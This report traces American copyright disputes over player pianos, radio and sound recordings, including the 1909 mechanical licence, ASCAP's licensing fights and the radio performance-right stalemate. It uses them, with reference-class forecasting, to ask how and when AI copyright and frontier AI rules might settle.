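# What Past Fights Between Copyright Industries and New Technologies Predict About AI Regulation

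## What is being predicted, and how past disputes are measured

American copyright law has grown largely out of disputes between incumbents (established industries whose income or control a new technology threatens) and entrants (the firms that bring the technology to market). Music publishers sued a maker of player-piano rolls at the start of the twentieth century, film studios sued Sony over its home video recorder in the 1970s, and record companies sued the file-sharing service Napster in 1999. The latest disputes are over generative AI, software that produces text, images or music after training on huge collections of existing work. Rosenblatt and Singer, in *How Long Does It Take For Copyright Law To Catch Up* (2026), counted more than 90 lawsuits by April of that year. Governments have also begun to write safety rules for the most capable AI models. If the earlier copyright disputes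 are a guide, when will the rules for AI settle, and what will they contain?

In this report, the law around a technology has "settled" once courts and legislatures stop making significant changes to the rules for it. A lawsuit settlement is an agreement between two parties to end a case, and it may leave the law unchanged even when a great deal of money changes hands.

### Two sets of rules

AI copyright rules determine whether a developer needs permission, or owes payment, to train a model on other people's books, songs and photographs, and who is responsible when the model's output resembles one of them. As in earlier disputes over new technologies, rights holders want control or payment, and the entrant argues that existing law already allows the new use. Most of the dispute takes place in federal courts, where judges apply a statute that Congress passed long before anyone had the technology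 in mind.

Frontier AI rules are laws and government orders aimed at the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They deal mainly with what safety tests a developer must run, what it must disclose, and whether a government may block a model's release. The first such rules already exist. The harms they address fall on the public at large, and no industry has quite the same role that songwriters or film studios have in a copyright case. Judges also lack a statute as old and detailed as the Copyright Act to apply to the new facts, so a legislature or an executive usually has to act first.

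Past copyright disputes bear directly on AI copyright rules but only by analogy on frontier AI rules. Rosenblatt and Singer, who teach in the music business programme at New York University, predict that litigation over AI will take years but decline to make any prediction about legislative reform. Much of frontier AI regulation is legislation, which is another reason to be careful about applying past disputes to it.

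### What copyright covers

Copyright protects an original work from the moment its author fixes it in a lasting form, such as ink on paper or a digital file. Nobody has to apply for it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* lists the exclusive rights that follow, including the rights to copy, adapt, and distribute the work and to perform or display it in public. For works created since 1978, these rights last for the author's life plus seventy years. Much of what people have posted online is therefore under copyright.

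Anyone may use ideas and facts. Copyright protects "only the expression of an idea, not the idea itself", according to *Copyright basics*, a guide from the US Patent and Trademark Office. A novelist may write about a sea captain who hunts a whale, but may not reprint another novelist's chapters about one. AI developers rely on a related distinction when they argue that they use works as data and have no interest in the expression, a position summarised in *Generative AI*, a talk by Samuelson (2025), a copyright scholar at Berkeley Law School. The plaintiffs reply that developers copied entire works, many times over, and chose creative ones.

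New machines cause trouble because the exclusive rights attach to particular acts, and it can be unclear whether using a new machine counts as one of them. The definition of a protected work adapts more easily, since the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* covers works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed". But when Congress wrote the law, it had not considered whether a roll of punched paper is a copy of a song, or whether a radio station performs a song in public when its listeners are at home. Someone has to settle such questions afterward.

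### How courts and Congress share the work

The Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights for limited times, and Congress passed the first federal copyright law in 1790. Courts interpret the current law in individual cases, where they see only the parties to the lawsuit. The standard account of this division of labour is in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that ended the studios' suit over the video recorder. The justices wrote that Congress has repeatedly "fashioned the new rules that new technology made necessary", and gave player pianos, library copying machines, cable television and the audio tape recorder as examples. They defended the courts' restraint by saying that Congress has both the authority and the means to weigh all the competing interests.

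These disputes tend to follow the same sequence. A new technology arrives that existing copyright law does not clearly cover, and an incumbent sues. Judges hesitate to extend old rights to a new activity without instructions from Congress, and the losing side then asks Congress for a new law.

Congress may also wait for the courts, which can stall the sequence. Samuelson recounts that while the *Sony* case was pending, members of Congress had bills before them that would have exempted home taping or put a compulsory licence on it, and they chose to hold off. Courts, however, sometimes act without express direction from Congress. For generations they have held people liable for infringement by others, although the Copyright Act contains no express provision for this. A forecast about AI copyright rules therefore has to allow for two institutions, each of which may act or wait for the other.

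### The terms on which disputes end

Five legal terms describe most of what the parties in these disputes have won or lost.

Fair use allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission, and an entrant who wins on this ground owes nothing. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* lists criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as typical purposes. Under it, judges weigh the purpose of the use, the type of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In *Sony*, the Supreme Court held that it is fair use for a viewer to record a television programme to watch later.

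A compulsory licence takes away the owner's power to refuse but keeps the right to be paid. For example, Rosenblatt and Singer explain that an internet radio station may play any sound recording if it pays a royalty set through a statutory process. The record company cannot refuse or demand a higher royalty.

In collective licensing, one body grants permission and collects fees for many rights holders. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), founded in 1914, sells radio stations a blanket licence to its members' songs, so a station need not ask about each one. Unlike under a compulsory licence, the owners have chosen to join, though the two arrangements may seem much the same to a station. Samuelson treats voluntary collective licensing and a collective scheme imposed by Congress as separate options for AI, and they would leave authors with very different bargaining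 power.

Secondary liability is responsibility for infringement that other people commit, such as the users of a device or service. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, in a case over customers who shared music illegally. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court held that a provider is not contributorily liable, the type of secondary liability at issue, just because it knows its customers infringe. It must have encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it (opinion reproduced by FindLaw).

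A safe harbour protects a company from liability if the company meets listed conditions. Congress created one for internet companies in 1998. To qualify, a provider such as Cox needs a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. A provider that falls short loses this protection but is not automatically liable. It has to defend itself under the ordinary rules, as Cox did.

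### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases, which together make up the reference class. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman illustrates both with an example from the 1970s, when he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After a year of good progress, the members wrote down how long they thought a finished draft would take, and their guesses clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

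The forecast for ten such teams would be that four produce nothing and six deliver a book after seven to ten years. None would deliver in two. This forecast is the baseline, the prediction to make when one knows only what kind of case it is. Details of the particular team can then shift it up or down, and the expert rated this team slightly below average. The book took eight years, and nobody ever taught from it. Kahneman calls the close match a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen class of cases gives a roughly correct forecast.

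The base rate in this story has two parts, and the 40% failure rate is the easier one to overlook. Someone who had asked only about published textbooks would have heard "seven to ten years" and missed the failures. Legal disputes carry the same risk, because an average taken over statutes that passed leaves out every technology for which Congress never passed one.

The prediction also depends heavily on which cases go into the reference class. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that rail projects overran their cost forecasts by 44.7% on average and road projects by 20.4%. A planner with a $100 million budget for a busway on its own concrete track should therefore expect to spend about $145 million if the busway is counted as rail, but about $120 million if it is counted as a road. Flyvbjerg asks for a class broad enough to be statistically meaningful and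 narrow enough to be truly comparable. He concedes that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, which would clearly include AI.

The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 past projects as the usual minimum for a forecast of this type. The American copyright record has only about six large disputes, which concerned player pianos, radio, cable television, home recording, photocopying and book scanning, and the internet. Nor were these disputes independent of each other. The Supreme Court relied on its earlier rulings about player pianos and cable television when it decided *Sony*, so the outcomes of earlier disputes helped shape a later one.

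Other writers define the class differently. Rosenblatt and Singer include only six ways of distributing music and warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few data points. A shorter version by Rosenblatt alone, the Copyright Clearance Center's *Copyright Law*, adds the photocopier. None of these sets comes near the minimum that Flyvbjerg's kind of forecasting requires. With so few cases, the method is closer to careful analogy than to statistics, and any number it produces needs wide margins of error.

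### Three measures of duration

Three measures of how long a dispute lasted give different answers. Each starts at mass-market arrival, the year the technology became widely available to ordinary people, and follows American law.

- Time to first ruling ends with the first binding high-court decision on the technology. That means a Supreme Court decision or, where the Supreme Court has never taken up the question, a decision by a federal appeals court, which binds only the lower courts in its own region.
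- Time to first statute ends when Congress passes the first law that it wrote with the technology in mind.
- Time to last change ends with the last court decision or statute that altered the rules in a way that mattered. Rosenblatt and Singer use this one for their published table of settlement times.

Different people need different measures. An investor who wants to know whether a product can stay on the market will watch for the first ruling. A songwriter who hopes for royalties from a machine the courts have just declared lawful will wait for the statute. A company that wants to sign a twenty-year contract will care about the last change.

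In a hypothetical case, a copying machine goes on sale in 1950, the Supreme Court rules on it in 1958, Congress passes a law for it in 1976, and an amendment closes a gap in that law in 1998. The dispute lasted 8, 26 or 48 years, depending on which event marks its end. The order of events can also vary, since Congress sometimes acts before any high court has ruled.

In real cases, people can also disagree about the dates. Thomas Edison recorded sound in 1877, but Rosenblatt and Singer start their count for phonograph records in 1901, when both cylinders and discs were being mass-produced. That choice shortens the count by 24 years. The end date is just as debatable. For radio, they stop at a 1995 statute that gave record companies royalties from digital stations. Congress extended those royalties to recordings from before 1972 only in 2018, and AM and FM stations still pay record companies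 nothing. Ending the count at the 2018 act instead would add 23 years.

Time to last change also has a weakness, because nobody can observe it until well after that change. A technology that reached the public in 2005 cannot show a duration of more than 21 years in 2026, even if its dispute continues, so recent technologies will tend to look quick. A dispute may also go quiet without being resolved because the incumbents now make their money elsewhere, as happened with home taping. Rosenblatt and Singer point out that record companies lost interest in it once listeners had taken up the compact disc, a format the industry had helped to launch.

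The natural starting point for AI copyright rules is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. The artificial neural networks underlying it date from the late 1950s, and counting from then would make the dispute look more than sixty years old. Frontier AI rules fit the measures less well. Some apply to a model before it is released to any market. Both states and Congress can pass such rules, so "first statute" may mean a state law or a federal one, and the two may be years apart.

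## Player pianos and the copyright law of 1909

A player piano plays from a long paper roll with holes in it. As the roll moves across a row of air ducts, each hole lets air into a duct, and the pressure works a device that sounds one note. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), which ended the main lawsuit over the rolls, Americans were using 70,000 to 75,000 of these instruments by 1902, and manufacturers made between 1 million and 1.5 million rolls that year. Phonograph records sold even faster. *Copyright's Communications Policy* (Wu, 2004) puts their sales at 2.8 million by 1899. About ten years later, Frank Dyer, president of the National Phonograph Company, counted more than 90 million over two decades, a figure that the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960) reprints.

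A manufacturer needed only one copy of the sheet music to make a roll. An arranger marked the position of each note on paper, a worker cut the holes, and a machine punched duplicates. Some manufacturers skipped the sheet music and copied a rival's roll. Most paid the composer nothing, but there was at least one exception. Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018) uses old court files to show that the Automatic Music Paper Company paid the songwriter Harry Kennedy a fee in 1882. The company later became part of the Aeolian Company, a leading player-piano maker, which kept up the practice.

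### Why a roll was not a copy

Kennedy also brought the first reported case. In *Kennedy v. McTammany* (1888), he and the Automatic Music Paper Company sued the inventor John McTammany over a roll of Kennedy's song "Cradle's Empty, Baby's Gone". A federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the roll was part of a machine and did not serve the purpose of sheet music. The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in 1892 because the case record had not been printed, without ruling on the question. In *Stern v. Rosey* (1901), music publishers sued over wax cylinders of two of their songs, and the appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the same result. The judges reasoned that even an expert musician could see no meaning in the marks on a cylinder.

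White-Smith, a Boston publisher, tried again with "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", two songs it had copyrighted in 1897. It sued the Apollo Company, which sold player pianos and rolls of both songs, and argued that copyright protects the order of the notes, however someone records them. Lawyers began taking testimony in about 1902, and White-Smith lost in the trial court in 1905, the appeals court in 1906 and the Supreme Court in February 1908, according to *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908) in The Talking Machine World, a record trade journal.

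The statute gave White-Smith the sole right of "copying" its songs, so the case depended on what a copy is. Justice Day, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, noted that the statute dealt with physical objects throughout. For instance, it required owners to deposit two copies with the Librarian of Congress and made infringers give up every unlawful sheet. He therefore defined a copy of a composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation". According to most of the testimony, even skilled roll makers could not read a roll as music, so a roll was not a copy. A broader definition would also have outlawed the music box, which was already familiar when Congress wrote the law. Congress had also amended the copyright laws several times since *Kennedy* without overturning that ruling, which Day took as a sign of consent.

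Day conceded that roll makers might be using compositions "for which they pay no value", but said this was a matter for the legislature. Justice Holmes accepted the result because of the earlier rulings but disagreed with the principle. He thought "anything that mechanically reproduces that collocation of sounds ought to be held a copy", and that if the statute was too narrow, Congress should widen it unless some outside consideration of policy stood in the way. Members of Congress already saw monopoly as such a consideration.

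Wu thinks the case could have gone either way, since copyright already covered translations and public performances, neither of which duplicates a physical object. But Congress had expressly amended the law in 1897 to add the performance right for music. This supports Day's view that a new right over piano rolls should also come from Congress.

### Composers, publishers and the fear of Aeolian

In June 1906 the bandleader John Philip Sousa and the operetta composer Victor Herbert told a joint hearing of the House and Senate patent committees that manufacturers were selling their work without paying them. Sousa also complained that young people used to sing together on summer evenings, and now one heard "these infernal machines going night and day". Senator Reed Smoot asked whether royalties would reduce the use of the machines and bring back the singing. Sousa did not think they would.

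Many of the publishers had already sold the right they were asking Congress to create. More than 80 leading music publishers had signed decades-long contracts that gave Aeolian exclusive roll rights to all the music they controlled or might later acquire. In return, Aeolian agreed to pay for a lawsuit to establish the right, and that lawsuit was *White-Smith*. Nathan Burkan, a young lawyer who wrote a pamphlet on Aeolian's behalf, said the company had spent $50,000 on the case. The publishers later prepared a second set of contracts, in case the right came from Congress instead of the courts.

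Rival roll makers saw that if the publishers won, Aeolian would control much of the country's popular music, and a competitor with a better piano would have little to play on it. The inventor G. Howlett Davis described the arrangement to Congress as "a complete monopolistic octopus", with Aeolian as the head and the composers as the suckers. In the *White-Smith* case, Burkan filed a brief for Victor Herbert in support of the publisher, while the Connorized Music Company and the instrument makers De Kleist and Wurlitzer backed Apollo.

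Record makers joined the copyright fight late. The Talking Machine World recalled that the trade "knew nothing and cared less" about the lawsuit when it began, and that manufacturers started lobbying only when the copyright bill reached Congress. Horace Pettit, a lawyer for the Victor Talking Machine Company, told the 1906 hearing that Victor would accept paying royalties on new songs if its own recordings also got copyright protection.

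Aeolian's defenders said that its opponents had exaggerated the danger. Burkan pointed out in his pamphlet that the contracts did not cover all popular music and excluded sound recordings. White-Smith's treasurer, Walter Bacon, called the charges absurd but complained that Aeolian had ignored his pleas to answer them before the committees. Mostly IP History finds that even the pamphlet leaves the impression that Aeolian would have dominated the market for rolls. On this evidence, it was reasonable to fear a monopoly in rolls. A monopoly in records was much less likely, although the remedy Congress chose would cover both.

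### How Congress arrived at two cents

The first bills grew out of conferences that the Librarian of Congress held with authors, publishers and other interested groups in 1905 and 1906. They would have given composers everything they wanted by granting copyright owners full control over any device that reproduced a work "to the ear". Under such a law, Aeolian's contracts would have taken effect as written.

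But player-piano makers had already suggested a compromise. John O'Connell, who represented several of them in New York, told the June 1906 hearing that his clients would not oppose some payment to composers if every manufacturer could use the music on the same terms. Congress took almost three more years to turn that offer into law. The Senate committee approved the full right by a divided vote, the House committee rejected it, and the bills died when that Congress ended in 1907. Members introduced new bills that December, some for the right and some against it. By then *White-Smith* was before the Supreme Court, and the committees decided to wait.

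The ruling in February 1908 weakened the extreme positions on both sides. Composers and publishers now knew that they would collect nothing without a new statute. Manufacturers, as Wu points out, still had to worry that Congress might grant the full right. At new hearings in March, most committee members accepted that composers should have some right over rolls and records, but disagreed about whether to attach a licence to it. Some witnesses doubted that Congress could constitutionally fix a price for private property. O'Connell and the chairman of the American Bar Association's copyright committee answered that Congress was creating a new right, so it could set conditions without taking anything from anyone.

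Smoot, who chaired the Senate committee, then suggested that the interested groups agree on a bill among themselves. Representatives of the songwriters, the piano makers and the record companies accepted a universal royalty. The songwriters and piano makers also accepted a flat rate of two cents, but the record companies thought it too high for cheap records. *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* (Litman, 1989) describes this kind of bargaining among affected industries as the standard way American copyright law has been written ever since.

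The bills in the Senate Judiciary Committee study show how the terms changed along the way.

| Date of bill | What a manufacturer would owe the copyright owner |
|---|---|
| May 1906 | Whatever the owner demanded, since the owner could refuse |
| 4 May 1908 | The lowest royalty any existing licensee paid, or a percentage of sales if there was none |
| 12 May 1908 (Sulzer) | Two cents a record, or 10% of the retail price of a roll |
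| 12 May 1908 (Currier) | Two cents a roll or record, one cent for small discs and cylinders |
| January 1909 | 5% of the manufacturer's receipts |
| February 1909 (Currier) | Two cents a roll or record |

Some music publishers still objected, and Congress left in June 1908 without passing a bill. A special House committee took up the competing versions in December. Congress passed the last of these at the start of March 1909, and the president signed it on March 4. The House committee wrote in its report that the mechanical right had taken more of its time than anything else in the bill, and that the licence was meant to prevent a monopoly.

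### What two cents bought

The U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909) gave composers control over mechanical reproduction, but most of that control ended with the first authorised roll or record. A composer could keep a new song off rolls and records entirely. Once the copyright owner had made a roll or record of it, or allowed someone else to, anyone could make another for two cents a copy. This compulsory licence, the first in federal copyright law, became known as the mechanical licence and still exists.

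At the time, the two-cent royalty was about 5% of the manufacturer's price, which implies a price of about 40 cents. In 1908, Aeolian published a list of its best-selling rolls, each of which had sold more than 25,000 copies. On sales of 25,000, a manufacturer would take in about $10,000 and owe $500. Because the royalty was a flat rate, it took a larger share of the price of cheaper goods. It was 10% of the price of a record that the manufacturer sold for 20 cents, which explains the record companies' objection.

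Composers believed the biggest hits sold at least 100,000 records. A new song that sold 100,000 would earn $2,000 in royalties, whichever companies made the records. The money went to the copyright owner, often a publisher, and the composer's share depended on their contract. The owner could demand sworn monthly production reports, and a manufacturer that failed to pay within thirty days of a written demand risked a penalty of up to three times the royalty.

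The right covered only songs published and copyrighted after the act took effect on July 1, 1909, so older music earned nothing from it. Record companies could still use Sousa's existing marches without paying, and Apollo could keep selling "Kentucky Babe". Courts later held that renewing an old copyright did not bring a song under the new rule.

The independent roll and record makers benefited most. They had won in court and owed nothing, but a new law might have shut them out of new music. In exchange for a small, predictable fee, they got permanent access to any song that a competitor had recorded. The deal became better for them over time, since the rate was still two cents in 1956, when the law professor Harry Henn wrote the Senate committee's study. Composers gained a new income but lost the power to bargain over its size. Wu notes that neither side has since made a serious effort to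 repeal the licence. By 2004 the rate had risen to 8.5 cents a song.

Aeolian lost the most. It had paid for the lawsuit, and the new law made its exclusive contracts nearly worthless, since once it issued a roll of a song, its rivals could issue their own. It kept some protection for its own workmanship. In 1912 it won a preliminary injunction under the 1909 act to stop the Royal Music Roll Company of Buffalo from copying its rolls. *Music Rolls and U.S. Copyright Law* (Rhodes, 2012) documents the case with a trade report from that year.

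### Recordings without a copyright

The 1909 act protected the song on a record but not the recording itself. Victor had asked for protection for recordings in 1906, because a competitor could make a metal mould from a finished disc and press duplicates without paying the singer. Paul Fuller, a lawyer who spoke for several of the groups behind the bill, replied that a record company had created nothing original and could rely on its patents. Congress sided with Fuller and did not extend federal copyright to sound recordings until 1971.

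Lind and Holz (2026), in *From Player Piano to Generative AI*, argue that the courts misclassified rolls and records as mere machinery and so left recorded performances without proper protection. That explains the law in 1908 but not over the next six decades, since Congress reversed the effect of *White-Smith* for new songs in just over a year and could have protected recordings at any time. Members introduced more than a dozen bills to do so.

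Those bills failed because too many groups had a reason to stop them. Rosenblatt and Singer describe the opposition:

- The musicians' union feared that a compulsory licence with a fixed royalty would weaken its members' bargaining power with record companies. It also had many members who never made records.
- Radio broadcasters did not want to pay for the records they played.
- Jukebox makers had a similar objection. The 1909 act had already excused most coin-operated machines from paying songwriters for public performances.
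- Music publishers and songwriters did not want to share royalties with performers and record companies.

Even supporters disagreed about whether the performer or the record company should own the new right. A 1940 congressional report said thinking on the subject had not yet "crystallized", and the Copyright Office used the same word in 1961.

In 1908 both sides had reason to fear leaving the law unchanged. In the dispute over recordings, however, two of the main parties, broadcasters and jukebox makers, could already use recordings for free, and a new law could only cost them money. Litman observes that Congress depends so heavily on industry negotiations that copyright bills stall whenever the talks do, and these two groups had little to gain from negotiating.

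The spread of bootleg albums in the late 1960s broke the deadlock, because record companies wanted one federal law against them instead of fifty state laws. For this they needed control only over copying and distribution, so they dropped their demand for a public performance right. Broadcasters no longer had to fear paying to play records, and Congress passed the Sound Recording Act in October 1971. The act contained no compulsory licence and, like the 1909 act, applied only to new work.

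Records became a mass-market product in 1901. The Supreme Court issued its first ruling 7 years later, in 1908, and Congress passed the first statute in 1909. By Rosenblatt and Singer's count, the last change came 70 years after 1901.

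## Radio stations against songwriters and record companies

When a radio station plays a record, it uses two works that American law treats separately. One is the song, which usually belongs to a songwriter or music publisher. The other is the recording, which usually belongs to a record company. Stations have paid to broadcast songs since the 1920s, but they still pay nothing to play recordings over the air. Broadcasters resisted paying for either. They lost to the songwriters largely because a court ruled early on that existing law covered broadcasts of songs. Record companies and performers needed Congress to create a new right, and broadcasters could block that.

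### How a broadcast became a public performance

The first scheduled public broadcast went out from Pittsburgh in November 1920, and by 1923 the United States had more than 500 stations. Most of the music they played was live. The 1909 Copyright Act gave the owner of a song control over its performance "publicly for profit", but stations argued that this did not cover their broadcasts because listeners were at home and did not buy tickets.

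The Supreme Court had already weakened the argument about tickets in *Herbert v. Shanley* (1917), when it ruled that a restaurant performs music for profit if it hires musicians to entertain diners, even if it charges nothing extra for the music. The argument about the audience failed in *Jerome H. Remick & Co. v. American Automobile Accessories Co.* (1925). Remick, a music publisher, had sued an Ohio company for broadcasting one of Remick's songs and lost at trial, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision. As Rosenblatt and Singer explain, the judges held that a broadcast is a public performance even though the audience has not gathered in one place. The judges also reasoned that a statute can apply to a situation Congress did not foresee, as long as its terms fairly cover it.

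Wu writes that judges from 1900 to 1976 were reluctant to give incumbents new rights against technologically advanced rivals. *Remick* is an exception, probably because ruling for songwriters required a smaller change to the law than it would have in the player-piano case. Songwriters already owned the right to perform their music in public, so the court only had to decide that a scattered audience was still public.

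Rosenblatt and Singer date radio's arrival as a mass medium for music to 1924, so the first appeals court ruling came about a year later. Congress did not write the rule into the statute until 1976, when it defined public performance to include transmissions that people receive in separate places.

### The blanket licence and the boycott of 1941

A right over performances is hard for one songwriter to enforce, because a band can play a song in any town on any night and leave no trace of it. ASCAP solved this with its blanket licence, for which a station paid a flat fee or a share of its revenue. Because ASCAP represented most of the popular songwriters, the licence also gave it great power over stations. A station that broadcast their songs without a licence risked damages of at least $250 for an infringement.

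Broadcasters founded a trade group, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), in 1923 to resist ASCAP's fees. The conflict intensified in 1932, when ASCAP began to charge a share of each station's advertising revenue that rose from 3% to 5% over three years. The Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against ASCAP in 1934, but the trial stopped the next year without a result. Several states, including Nebraska and Florida, passed laws to restrain ASCAP.

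Broadcasters also asked Congress for help. In 1935 the Senate passed a bill that would have removed the $250 minimum, but the House never did. Wider attempts to revise copyright law in the 1920s and 1930s collapsed along with the industry talks behind them. Litman quotes a 1932 House debate in which one member said it was impossible to write a copyright bill on the floor, and another replied that it was evidently impossible in committee too.

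So in 1939 the broadcasters set up a competitor, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), which signed songwriters and publishers and offered stations its own blanket licence. ASCAP's contracts with the stations were due to expire at the end of 1940, and it proposed new terms that would have roughly doubled what the industry paid. On January 1, 1941, the NBC and CBS networks and most stations stopped playing ASCAP songs.

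For ten months, radio stations played BMI's catalogue and music whose copyright had expired, such as the songs of Stephen Foster. BMI also recruited writers of country, blues and Latin music, many of whom ASCAP had neglected. Listeners put up with the change. ASCAP's members were losing both their radio income and their best advertising, and in October the two big networks signed a new agreement with ASCAP at much lower rates. The rate for local stations fell from 5% of revenue to 2.25%.

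### How antitrust law took the place of a statute

The Justice Department stepped in again while the boycott was being prepared. In December 1940 it announced that it would bring criminal antitrust charges against ASCAP, BMI and the two networks. Early in 1941 BMI and then ASCAP accepted consent decrees, court orders whose terms a defendant agrees to without a trial. The decrees have changed several times since but remain in force. The Congressional Research Service's *On the Radio* (2025), a briefing by Congress's own research staff, lists their main requirements:

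- ASCAP and BMI may acquire only a nonexclusive right to license a song, so a station can still make a deal directly with the songwriter.
- They must offer the same terms to similar applicants and cannot favour one station over its rival.
- They must accept any songwriter who meets minimum membership requirements.

Under a 1950 amendment to ASCAP's decree, a federal judge in New York sets a reasonable fee if a station and ASCAP cannot agree on one. BMI's decree gained a similar procedure in 1994.

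Wu treats compulsory licences as the usual product of copyright disputes in this period. Congress never enacted one for songs on the radio, but the decrees came to have much the same effect. A station that applies for a licence gets one, and the songwriters' organisation cannot insist on any price it likes. Songwriters kept a permanent income from radio but lost much of their power to bargain over it, while broadcasters accepted that they had to pay.

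The bargain was possible because each side could hurt the other. *Remick* had made it illegal to broadcast a song without permission, so ASCAP could threaten to withdraw its music. The broadcasters could threaten to stop using ASCAP's music once they had a catalogue of their own.

### Records that anyone could play

Recordings were a minor part of early radio. Stations played them by holding a microphone up to a phonograph horn. Regulators discouraged recorded music by requiring stations to announce frequently that it was recorded and by barring large stations from playing records at all. The first regular disc-jockey programme, Martin Block's *Make Believe Ballroom* on WNEW in New York, started in 1935 and soon had imitators across the country.

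Performers and record companies now saw stations filling hours of airtime for the price of a few records. The bandleader Paul Whiteman and his record company, RCA, each claimed the right to stop a New York station from playing his records, some of which were labeled "Not Licensed for Radio Broadcast". In *RCA v. Whiteman* (1940), the federal appeals court in New York ruled against both, so a station that bought a record could play it as often as it liked. Judge Learned Hand wrote that whatever rights they might have had in the performance ended once RCA sold the record, and that a notice on the label could not preserve them.

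Three years earlier, Pennsylvania's highest court had reached the opposite result under state law for another bandleader, Fred Waring. Hand declined to follow it, and the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal.

After *Whiteman*, performers had little to bargain with except their labour. In August 1942 the musicians' union stopped its members from making records, and it held out against the biggest companies for more than two years. It won a fee on each record sold, which the record companies, not the stations, paid into a fund for unemployed musicians. In 1946 Congress made it a crime to coerce a station into paying for the use of records. Unlike ASCAP, performers could not withhold a legal permission that stations needed, since the stations already owned the discs.

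Congress did not extend federal copyright to recordings of any kind until 1971. The Congressional Research Service counts at least 19 bills between 1926 and 1971 that would have protected recordings against copying, public performance or both. Early versions of the 1976 copyright revision included a performance right with a compulsory licence. Its supporters dropped it because the controversy threatened to delay the whole revision, which had already taken two decades. Congress instead asked the Copyright Office to study the question. The Office recommended a performance right in 1978 and 1991, and Congress held several hearings in between but did not change the law.

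### The right that Congress granted in 1995

Record companies had long valued radio play as advertising for their records, but they now feared that listeners would make perfect copies of digital broadcasts instead of buying the disc. Congress responded with the Digital Performance Right in Sound Recordings Act of 1995. It created a performance right for recordings but limited it to "digital audio transmission" and exempted ordinary broadcasts by licensed stations, including digital ones.

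The Senate committee argued that airplay promoted records and said it did not want to upset a relationship that benefited both industries. It also noted that broadcasts are free to the public and that stations must serve their local communities as a condition of their licences.

As a result, the royalty for a recording depends on how it reaches the listener.

| How the listener hears the recording | What the service owes for it |
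|---|---|
| AM or FM broadcast | Nothing |
| The same station's programme over the internet | A royalty set by federal copyright royalty judges |
| Satellite radio, or an internet station such as Pandora's | A royalty set by federal copyright royalty judges |
| A service where listeners pick each song, such as Spotify | Whatever the record company agrees to accept |

In 2021, internet stations that carried advertising owed $0.0021 each time a listener heard a recording. A station that streamed a song to 10,000 people owed $21, but it owed nothing for another 10,000 who heard it over the air. By law, half of the money from the compulsory licence goes to the copyright owner, 45% to the featured artists and 5% to backing musicians and singers.

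The 1995 act passed Congress for much the same reason as the 1971 act, which was that it did not make broadcasters pay. Most of the businesses that would pay under it were small or did not exist yet. Internet radio had just started, and services that let listeners choose each song were still several years away. Rosenblatt and Singer treat the act as the end of the 71-year dispute over radio, because so much listening has since moved to services that pay. AM and FM stations are still covered by the 1940 rule.

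### Why local stations keep winning

Rosenblatt and Singer attribute the broadcasters' success to geography. For decades, federal rules barred any company from owning more than a few stations, so no company came to dominate radio nationally. Congress abolished the national limit in 1996 and the big chains bought many more stations, but the four largest ended up with less than a fifth of the roughly 15,000 stations. The rest belong mostly to small and medium-sized businesses across the country. Each of the 435 House districts has about 34 stations on average.

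The record industry has most of its business in New York, Tennessee, California and Florida, so record companies are important constituents in only a few states. Nearly every member of Congress hears from a local radio station owner.

Cosponsor counts in Congress fit this account. In every Congress since 2007, allies of the broadcasters have introduced a nonbinding resolution opposing any new royalty on local radio. The resolution lets members declare their position early. By December 2025, the current version had 225 cosponsors in the House, more than half its members, while the American Music Fairness Act, the competing bill to create a royalty, had 11.

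Geography cannot be the whole explanation. Broadcasters were also spread across the country in the 1930s, when they failed to get Congress to weaken ASCAP's legal remedies. They needed a new law then, whereas in the dispute over recordings they only have to block one, which is much easier. The parent companies of NBC and CBS also owned major record labels for decades, which may have softened the record industry's opposition.

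The broadcasters' arguments have weakened somewhat. Record companies once valued airplay so highly that they secretly paid stations for it, a practice called payola. But AM and FM radio's share of Americans' listening time fell from 51% in 2014 to 36% in 2024, according to survey data that Rosenblatt and Singer cite. The NAB also warns that a royalty would harm local news, but the Congressional Research Service says the evidence is inconclusive on how important radio is as a news source. In a 2025 survey, about 11% of adults said they often got news from radio, and stations employed fewer than 4% of the country's journalists in 2024.

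### The dispute in 2026

The American Music Fairness Act would extend the 1995 right to AM and FM broadcasts. *The American Music Fairness Act* (2026), a post on The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for artists, describes the bill's concessions to small stations. A qualifying station with less than $100,000 in annual revenue would pay $10 a year. Most others with revenue below $1.5 million would pay $500, or $100 if they are public broadcasters. For larger stations, the copyright royalty judges would set the rate and could take the promotional value of airplay into account. Oxenford (2025) notes in *Congressional Hearing on American Music Fairness Act Proposing New Music Royalty* that stations would owe this royalty in addition to what they already pay songwriters through ASCAP, BMI and two smaller organisations, SESAC and GMR.

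In December 2025 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the bill, where Gene Simmons of the rock band KISS testified. It was the first Senate hearing on the subject in 16 years, according to *Senate challenges radio industry in hearing over performance rights* (Robertson, 2025). Huppe (2025), the head of SoundExchange, which collects the digital royalties, reminded the senators that the chairman of the full Judiciary Committee had sponsored a similar bill in 2009 with support from both parties. The committee approved that bill, but the full Senate never voted on it.

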